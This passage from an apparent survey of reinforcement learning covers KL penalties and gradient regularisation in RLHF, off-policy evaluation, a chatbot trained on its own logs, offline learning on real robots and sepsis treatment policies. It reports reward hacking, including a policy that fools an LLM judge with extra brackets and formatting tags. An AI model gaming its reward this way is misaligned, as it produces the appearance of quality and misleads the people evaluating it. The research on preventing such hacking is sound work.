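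V·e^(2R)·√(C·L/n),

where C measures how well the data covers that policy, V limits the range of the implied rewards, and L grows with the logarithm of the number of possible policies. DPO's guarantee depends instead on the worst-covered policy that it could choose.

Because of the exponential, limiting the shortfall to 0.1 with R = 5, V = 10, C = 2 and L = 20 would take about 200 trillion comparisons, even if the constant the formula omits is 1. Huang and colleagues note that the Bradley–Terry rule itself causes the exponential, so other guarantees of this kind have it too. They have no method for finding the best β from the data.

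Some reward errors call for penalising a different quantity rather than using a different divergence. According to Kwa and colleagues, Laidlaw and colleagues showed in 2024 that a KL penalty on action probabilities can be ineffective, and proposed penalising changes in how often the policy visits each state. The heavy-tail theorem also applies to a KL penalty on these visit frequencies.

### Penalties with the wrong gradient

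Software cannot sum over all possible responses, so it estimates the KL divergence from sampled tokens. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two common estimators. K1 is log(π/π_ref), and K3 is π_ref/π − 1 − log(π_ref/π), which usually varies less. Both equal the true KL divergence on average, but the gradient used in training may still be wrong. A developer can subtract the estimate from the reward, where training treats it as a fixed number, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. Each placement leaves out part of the true gradient, but for K1 in the reward the missing part averages zero, so the gradient is correct on average.

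Suppose the reference picks token A 90% of the time and token B 10%, while the policy picks A 99% of the time. The penalty should pull the policy back towards the reference. The table shows the average pull on the log-odds of A, calculated for this example, and what Shah and colleagues saw when they trained language models on maths problems.

| Estimator | Placement | Pull in the example | Training |
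|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | 0.024 towards the reference | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | None | Sometimes unstable |
| K3 | Reward | 0.066 away from the reference | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | 0.090 towards the reference | Stable |

K3 in the reward has the opposite of the intended effect. The estimate is 6.7 for B, which the policy has made too rare, and almost zero for A, so subtracting it from the reward discourages B further. K1 in the loss adds noise but has no effect on average. K3 in the loss, which GRPO made popular, follows the gradient of the KL divergence in the other direction, from the reference to the policy.

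Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters trained this way scored on average 6% higher on maths and 19% higher on science questions than one trained with K3 in the loss. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the gains were 16% and 4%. An experiment that finds a KL penalty useless or harmful may therefore have tested a faulty version of it.

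### Avoiding sharp peaks and outliers

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared length of the reward's gradient. This steers training away from sharp peaks, where a small change in the policy would change the reward a lot. If two nearly identical responses are about equally good but get very different rewards, the reward must be wrong for at least one of them.

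The method needs no reference model. The learner computes the gradient, takes a small trial step along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference between the two. The table compares training with this method, with a KL penalty and with neither. The first three rows give the win rate against reference answers on general instructions, and the others give accuracy on school maths problems. An LLM judge is a language model that marks the answers, in this case after being given the correct solution.

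| Source of the reward | Model size | Neither | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Reward model | 1.5 billion | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Reward model | 3 billion | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| LLM judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| LLM judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Fixed rule | 0.5 billion | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
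| Fixed rule | 1.5 billion | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

The gradient penalty came first in every row, and its lead over the KL penalty was clearest with the LLM judge. On general instructions, the same language model supplied both the training preferences and the final verdicts, so those scores measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

The supporting proof assumes continuous actions and a policy with normally distributed noise, and a language model has neither. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that the method might favour a peak that is flat but wrong. For example, a reward model that generally rewards longer answers would create such a peak, because making a padded answer a little longer barely changes its reward.

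They also tested resetting the reference to the current policy at regular intervals. In theory, the optimum after i rounds is π_ref·exp(i·r/β), the same as for a fixed reference with a penalty of β/i. But a model with 1 billion parameters won 78.1% of summary comparisons with resets and 62.2% without, and no fixed β matched the resets. The final policy therefore depends on how it is trained as well as on the objective. A larger model from another family gained nothing from resets.

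Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, object that a KL penalty restricts the probability of each token, so it can penalize a good response for unusual wording. They train a reward model to compress each whole response into a few features that predict human preference, then penalize the response according to how far its features lie from those typical of the model before reinforcement learning. They measure this with Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in features that normally vary little.

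Responses that exploited the reward were distant outliers across four language models and 15 datasets. Miao and colleagues also use the share of responses that are outliers as a warning during training. At their suggested threshold of 1%, about one normal response in a hundred would count as an outlier by chance, so only a larger share is a warning. However, the distance depends on features the reward model has learned, so neither the penalty nor the warning would catch a flaw that leaves those features looking normal.

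### The case for keeping the penalty

The comparison with gradient penalties also provides good evidence for the KL penalty, which beat training with neither penalty in all five rows where a learned model supplied the reward. With the LLM judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 37.5% accuracy. Without a penalty, it learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and formatting tags, and accuracy fell to 1.9%. With a KL penalty, accuracy rose to 55.5%. The penalty limited how much of the reward's error the policy could exploit, even though the KL-penalized objective permits harmful policies in theory.

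When the reward was a fixed rule, the penalty lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% in the smaller model and made little difference in the larger one. A rule that checks the answer makes fewer errors for the penalty to guard against, so the penalty's restriction on learning matters more. Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models dropped the penalty for such tasks, while the Kimi team kept it for stability.

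The KL penalty can also be worth keeping because it stabilises training. Shah and colleagues trained models on responses from policies that were many updates old, which saves time on large systems. Training was unstable without a penalty, but a β of only 0.005 stabilised it, whether they used K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. The answers were checked automatically, so the benefit did not come from guarding against a faulty reward model. According to earlier work they cite, regularly resetting the reference policy could also recover performance lost to the penalty.

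A small KL divergence also limits how much quality the policy can lose, whatever the reward gets wrong. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between two policies is at most √(KL/2). If quality lies between 0 and 1, a policy within 0.02 nats of the reference can lose at most 0.1 of average quality. At 2 nats the bound reaches 1 and no longer rules out any loss. In the example with padded answers, where quality ranges over 2 points, the bound at the best value of β allows a loss of about 1.5, which is more than the reference would lose by falling to the lowest quality. Evidence that the penalty helps at useful settings therefore has to come from experiments.

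## Tests on people, robots and patient records

Most of the experiments described so far ran in simulators, where a bad policy wastes only computing time. Before a new policy treats patients or controls an expensive robot, someone has to decide whether to use it, based on records that a different policy produced. The chatbot and robot studies in this section let the new policies act and measured the results, while the sepsis studies only estimated what would have happened if the new policies had been used.

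### Checking a policy from old records

Off-policy evaluation means estimating a policy's return from another policy's records. The usual method is importance sampling, which reweights the records so that they resemble what the new policy would have produced. With N recorded episodes, the estimate is

(w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N·R_N)/N,

where Rₙ is the return of episode n, and wₙ is the product of the importance ratios of all its actions. An episode that the new policy is twice as likely to produce counts double. The estimate is right on average if the old policy sometimes takes every action that the new one takes, and if the records contain everything that influenced both the actions and the outcome.

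Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain why this often fails for a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state. An episode gets zero weight if any recorded action differs from the policy's choice. Suppose the behaviour policy took the new policy's action 80% of the time at each of 20 steps. Only 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, of episodes would match at every step, so 10,000 episodes would leave about 115, each with a weight of about 87.

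Suppose also that 80% of patients survived under the old policy and 85% would survive under the new one. The estimate for the new policy has a standard error of 8.5 percentage points, mostly because the number of matching records varies by chance. Weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N, lowers the standard error to 3.3 points but introduces some bias. The estimate for the old policy uses all 10,000 records and has a standard error of 0.4 points.

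In 2015, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh used such estimates in a release rule called high-confidence policy improvement. A new policy replaces the baseline only if a lower confidence bound on its return exceeds the baseline's return. In the example, the 95% lower bound averages 71% with ordinary importance sampling and 79.5% with weighted importance sampling. Both are below the baseline's 80%, so the rule would reject the better policy more often than not.

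According to *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018), Thomas and colleagues compared a concentration inequality, a t-test and the bootstrap as ways to compute the bound. The bootstrap repeats the estimate on random resamples of the records. The t-test assumes that the average of the weighted returns is roughly normal. Thomas and colleagues called policies that pass the t-test "semi-safe" because this assumption may be false. A few very large weights make the assumption less plausible.

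When Laroche and colleagues implemented the rule to compare it with SPIBB, they mixed the learned policy with the baseline in steps of 10% and kept the mixture with the highest lower bound. Mixing makes the estimate much more precise, whether or not the learned policy is any good. In the example, the data are equivalent to 115 records for evaluating the learned policy alone, about 3,000 for a mixture that follows the baseline half the time, and about 9,500 for one that follows it 90% of the time.

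*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies the rule repeatedly to a driving policy and expects performance to rise monotonically. But the chance of approving at least one worse policy can grow with the number of tests. If each worse candidate has a 5% chance of passing, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 40%.

### A chatbot trained on its own chat logs

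In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) avoided the problem of evaluation by letting people talk to the finished policies. They first put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies. They then trained new chatbots on this fixed batch, treating each word as an action chosen from a vocabulary of 20,000. The reward combined signs of user enjoyment, such as positive sentiment, long messages and laughter, with a bonus for asking questions.

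The KL penalty discouraged the bots from moving away from a language model trained on ordinary text before reinforcement learning. Some versions also lowered uncertain value estimates by running the critic several times with random parts switched off and using the lowest result. After training, 90 paid workers chatted with the bots and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy.

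| Method | KL penalty | Quality | Sum of five ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ adapted to words | No | 1.64 | 10.6 |
| Q-learning | No | 1.87 | 10.9 |
| Q-learning, pessimistic | No | 1.85 | 11.1 |
| Q-learning | Yes | 2.38 | 14.0 |
| Q-learning with a soft maximum | Yes | 2.33 | 14.7 |
| The same, several language models averaged | Yes | 2.60 | 14.4 |

The printed total for plain Q-learning is 11.91, but the five ratings add up to 10.92. With either figure, the KL penalty made a clear difference and pessimism alone made almost none. The bots trained by plain Q-learning asked a question in every turn and filled each reply to the 30-word limit with phrases such as "where did you say to me?". The BCQ bot chose among words that the language model proposed, but its critic had drifted so far from ordinary language that the bot picked unlikely ones.

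In a footnote, Jaques and colleagues report that bots trained with the KL penalty drew more of the rewarded reactions than the original language model but did not get better quality ratings from users. They attribute this to rewards that left out much of what makes a good conversation. The penalty prevented degradation relative to the original model, but did not make the training worthwhile in users' judgement. All the ratings were low, and even the best bot scored only 2.60 out of 7 for quality.

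Among the models trained on a single reward, all with the KL penalty, the one rewarded for positive sentiment got the best ratings, with a sum of 15.4. The one trained on users' explicit upvotes and downvotes got only 13.0, perhaps because users rarely voted. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the order of most of the other rewards is uncertain.

### Robots that did worse than their data

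Robot studies can compare a learned policy with the policy that collected its data by running both on the same machine. Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues (2023) did this in *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware*, using TriFinger robots, which have three arms around an arena containing a cube. In the Push task, the robot moves the cube to a target position. In the Lift task, it picks the cube up and holds it at a given position and angle.

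An expert policy trained in simulation collected 16 hours of expert data for Push and 20 for Lift. The "mixed" data came from policies saved at different stages of training. The "weak and expert" data combined equal numbers of trajectories from the expert and from a weaker, noisy policy, and the "half expert" data contained only the expert trajectories from that set. CRR and AWAC are batch methods that, like IQL, train the policy by advantage-weighted imitation. The table shows success rates on the real robots in percent, averaged over five training runs.

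| Training data | Data itself | Imitation | CRR | AWAC | IQL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, expert | 92 | 74 | 87 | 80 | 75 | 54 |
| Push, half expert | 92 | 66 | 78 | 76 | 70 | 48 |
| Push, weak and expert | 51 | 48 | 84 | 69 | 68 | 14 |
| Push, mixed | 49 | 29 | 30 | 61 | 66 | 2 |
| Lift, expert | 66 | 27 | 57 | 24 | 29 | 0 |
| Lift, half expert | 68 | 15 | 38 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Lift, weak and expert | 40 | 2 | 17 | 3 | 11 | 0 |
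| Lift, mixed | 42 | 0 | 18 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

CQL scored lower than plain imitation on every Push dataset and never succeeded at the Lift task with these settings, although Gürtler and colleagues searched for better ones. AWAC and IQL also scored slightly lower than imitation on some Lift datasets, but by less than the variation between training runs.

Every method fell short of the expert. In the "weak and expert" Push data, the expert trajectories succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 84% for the best learned policy. Some methods scored above the average of that data, but the weak policy's trajectories had lowered the average.

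Adding poor data to good data could also hurt performance. The "weak and expert" dataset contains the same expert trajectories as "half expert", plus weak ones. On Lift, CRR's success rate was 38% with "half expert" but 17% with "weak and expert". On Push, the weak trajectories did not hurt CRR.

The simulated version of the benchmark was easier. On Lift with expert data, AWAC succeeded in 75% of attempts in simulation, against 87% for the expert, but in only 24% on the real robots, against 66% for the expert. Doubling the measurement noise in simulation lowered success only slightly, so noise alone does not explain the gap. Gürtler and colleagues suspect that the complicated contact between the soft fingertips and the cube contributes, as does bending of the robot's parts. The simulator was still useful for choosing settings. The settings that worked best on one simulated Lift dataset raised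 IQL's success on the real expert data from 29% to 48%.

Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2022), in *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source*, used the kind of data that a robot's owner is more likely to have. It came from a hand-written program that controlled a Franka robot arm and mostly succeeded. They compared imitation with IQL, AWAC and MOREL. MOREL learns a model of the environment and trains the policy in it. The scores below are the highest reward in each trial, averaged over 12 trials. Each method's score uses the best of four ways to represent the robot's state and commands.

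| Task | Data itself | Imitation | IQL | AWAC | MOREL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Slide a lid | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Lift a lid | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Pick and place a lid | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

IQL beat imitation at sliding and lifting, and imitation beat all three batch methods at picking and placing, the hardest task. Zhou and colleagues emphasise this comparison, but the comparison with the program that collected the data (first column) matters more for safety, and no learned policy matched that program's average score. With 12 trials per policy, the gap on any single task could be chance, but it appeared on all four tasks, even though picking the best of four representations should have raised the learned policies' scores.

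Some policies also crashed the arm violently, in 6 of the 48 combinations of batch method, task and representation, but never with imitation. IQL was among the methods that crashed it, although its critic learns only from recorded actions. In all six cases, the policy commanded absolute joint positions, so a wrong output could cause a large movement. No policy that commanded changes from the current position crashed the arm. Zhou and colleagues compare such commands to confining the policy to a small region around the current state. This limit seems to have protected the robot when the learning method's own constraint did not.

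Batch methods had an advantage on unfamiliar tasks. When the target moved along a circle, a square or a figure eight, the imitation policy failed to complete the shape, while the batch methods mostly followed it. Data from other tasks could help or hurt. IQL scored 0.81 at picking and placing when trained on sliding data, but 0.60 when trained on pick-and-place data. However, adding pick-and-place data to its sliding and lifting data lowered its lifting score from 0.86 to 0.68.

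### Sepsis policies and the patients who drop out

Sepsis is a harmful immune response to infection. Intensive-care doctors treat the low blood pressure it causes with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, which narrow the blood vessels, but the best doses are uncertain. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a policy, the AI Clinician, on hospital records to choose these doses. It assigns each four hours of a patient's data to one of 750 states and chooses among 25 combinations of doses. Its reward is 100 if the patient survives for 90 days and −100 otherwise.

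The policy may choose only actions that clinicians took relatively often, a safeguard much like a support constraint. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) explain this in a later reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. In 513 of the 750 states, the chosen action accounted for more than 5% of the recorded decisions. This protects against estimates based on a few patients who happened to do well, but whole treatments are still hard to compare because the average record has about 14 steps. If clinicians chose the policy's action half the time at each step, the policy would match only about one 14-step record in 16,000.

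Gottesman and colleagues tested how well such evaluation works on records of 19,275 sepsis patients. They split the records at random 50 times, each time training a policy on 80% of them and evaluating it on the rest. The estimates from ordinary importance sampling had a spread many orders of magnitude wider than the possible range of −100 to 100. Estimates from a model of the environment were steadier, at around 70. But with discounting and stays of average length, a policy under which every patient survived would score only about 50.

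A mixed estimator, which combines weighted importance sampling with the model, scored the learned policy higher than the clinicians, but this apparent lead disappeared without the model. Gottesman and colleagues also found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. These patients usually get aggressive treatment and often die, and the records include almost none who went untreated, so the data provide little evidence against withholding treatment.

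Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, found that in most of Komorowski and colleagues' 500 models, a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the clinicians did. They argue that the evaluation leaves out the difficult cases. If the learned policy differs from the clinicians whenever a patient is very ill, those patients' records get almost no weight, so their deaths lower the clinicians' score but barely affect the policy's.

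Suppose, for example, that 1,000 patients are mildly ill, of whom 5% die, and 1,000 are severely ill, of whom 45% die. The new policy treats mild cases exactly as clinicians do but withholds a drug from all severe patients, whereas clinicians withhold it from one in a thousand. If withholding the drug raises the death rate in severe cases to 60%, the policy's true death rate is 32.5%, compared with the clinicians' 25%. There is a 37% chance that every severe patient in the records received the drug, and weighted importance sampling then estimates the policy's death rate at 5%. If exactly one did not receive it, the estimate is 2.5% if that patient lived and 52.5% if the patient died.

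In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues agree that the no-drug policy scores well because its evaluation keeps only the healthiest patients. They deny that the same applies to the AI Clinician, which on average gives more vasopressors and less fluid than clinicians do. This shows that the AI Clinician's score did not come from withholding all treatment, but it does not show that the patients whose treatment matched its choices were as ill as the others. They also report that simulated patients in their model had a death rate of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% for real patients. The simulation followed the clinicians' policy, so this agreement is only weak evidence that the model is accurate for a different policy.

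Jeter and colleagues' reproduction is weaker evidence than their argument. It used only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs, and one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones. The resulting policy recommended no treatment for one patient through hours of dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues reply that one patient's case under a different model proves nothing about their own model.

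The objection to four-hour steps is stronger. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and then recovers after a vasopressor within one step, the record may show the drug alongside a normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues accept that four hours is coarse and call it a compromise with the available data. Researchers were still studying the choice of step length in 2025 (*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*).

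Both sides agree that the original study tested the policy only on past records, and Komorowski and colleagues write that it is nowhere near ready to be a medical device. Readers can still mistake estimates for results when others repeat them. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to such recommendations, cites a potential fall in sepsis mortality from about 13% to about 5%. That figure is an estimate of what such systems might achieve, not an outcome measured in patients treated using their recommendations.

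### Better, or only easier to evaluate?

*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) recommends keeping a policy within the actions that clinicians took as one way to get more confident value estimates. The gain can be large, since a policy that agrees with clinicians 95% of the time at each step matches every step of 36% of 20-step records, compared with 1.2% at 80% agreement. These percentages are the same whether the policy's departures from clinicians' choices help or harm patients, so closeness makes harm easier to detect but is not evidence of benefit. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* describes its learned policies as similar in important aspects to those of physicians, but that similarity doesn't show that the policies benefit patients either.

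Staying close to the clinicians' policy can fail to protect patients if clinicians act on something the records leave out. Suppose 30% of the patients in one recorded state look unwell to an experienced doctor, but nothing in the records shows it. With a drug, 80% of patients survive, whether or not they look unwell. Without it, 50% of those who look unwell survive, compared with 90% of the others. Clinicians give the drug to exactly the patients who look unwell.

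| Policy | Survival estimated from records | True survival |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 87% | 87% |
| Drug for 30%, chosen at random | 87% | 79% |
| Drug for nobody | 90% | 78% |

The random policy gives the drug as often as clinicians do, so its measured KL divergence from them is zero and every record has a weight of 1. Survival is still eight percentage points lower, because the policy gives the drug to the wrong patients. No proximity constraint that uses only the recorded state can prevent this, and more records of the same kind would not reveal it. Pessimism based on the number of records fails for the same reason.

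The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* identifies clinicians' unrecorded impressions as a likely source of such bias. It advises readers to treat most of these algorithms' outputs as hypotheses and calls for prospective tests before any of the algorithms guides treatment. *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* reports only that its policy was associated with lower mortality in records set aside for testing, and calls for validation on outside data before bedside trials.

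More recent work still relies on associations between policies and patients' outcomes. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) trains all its policies with CQL at the same α, so that differences between them come from the reward, and uses a random policy as a check. This is a weak test for the problem Jeter and colleagues raised, because a learned policy may agree with clinicians mostly in mild cases, where patients tend to survive anyway, while a random policy agrees equally rarely in mild and severe cases. Comparing patients of similar severity would be a better check, though it could account only for the kinds of severity in the records.
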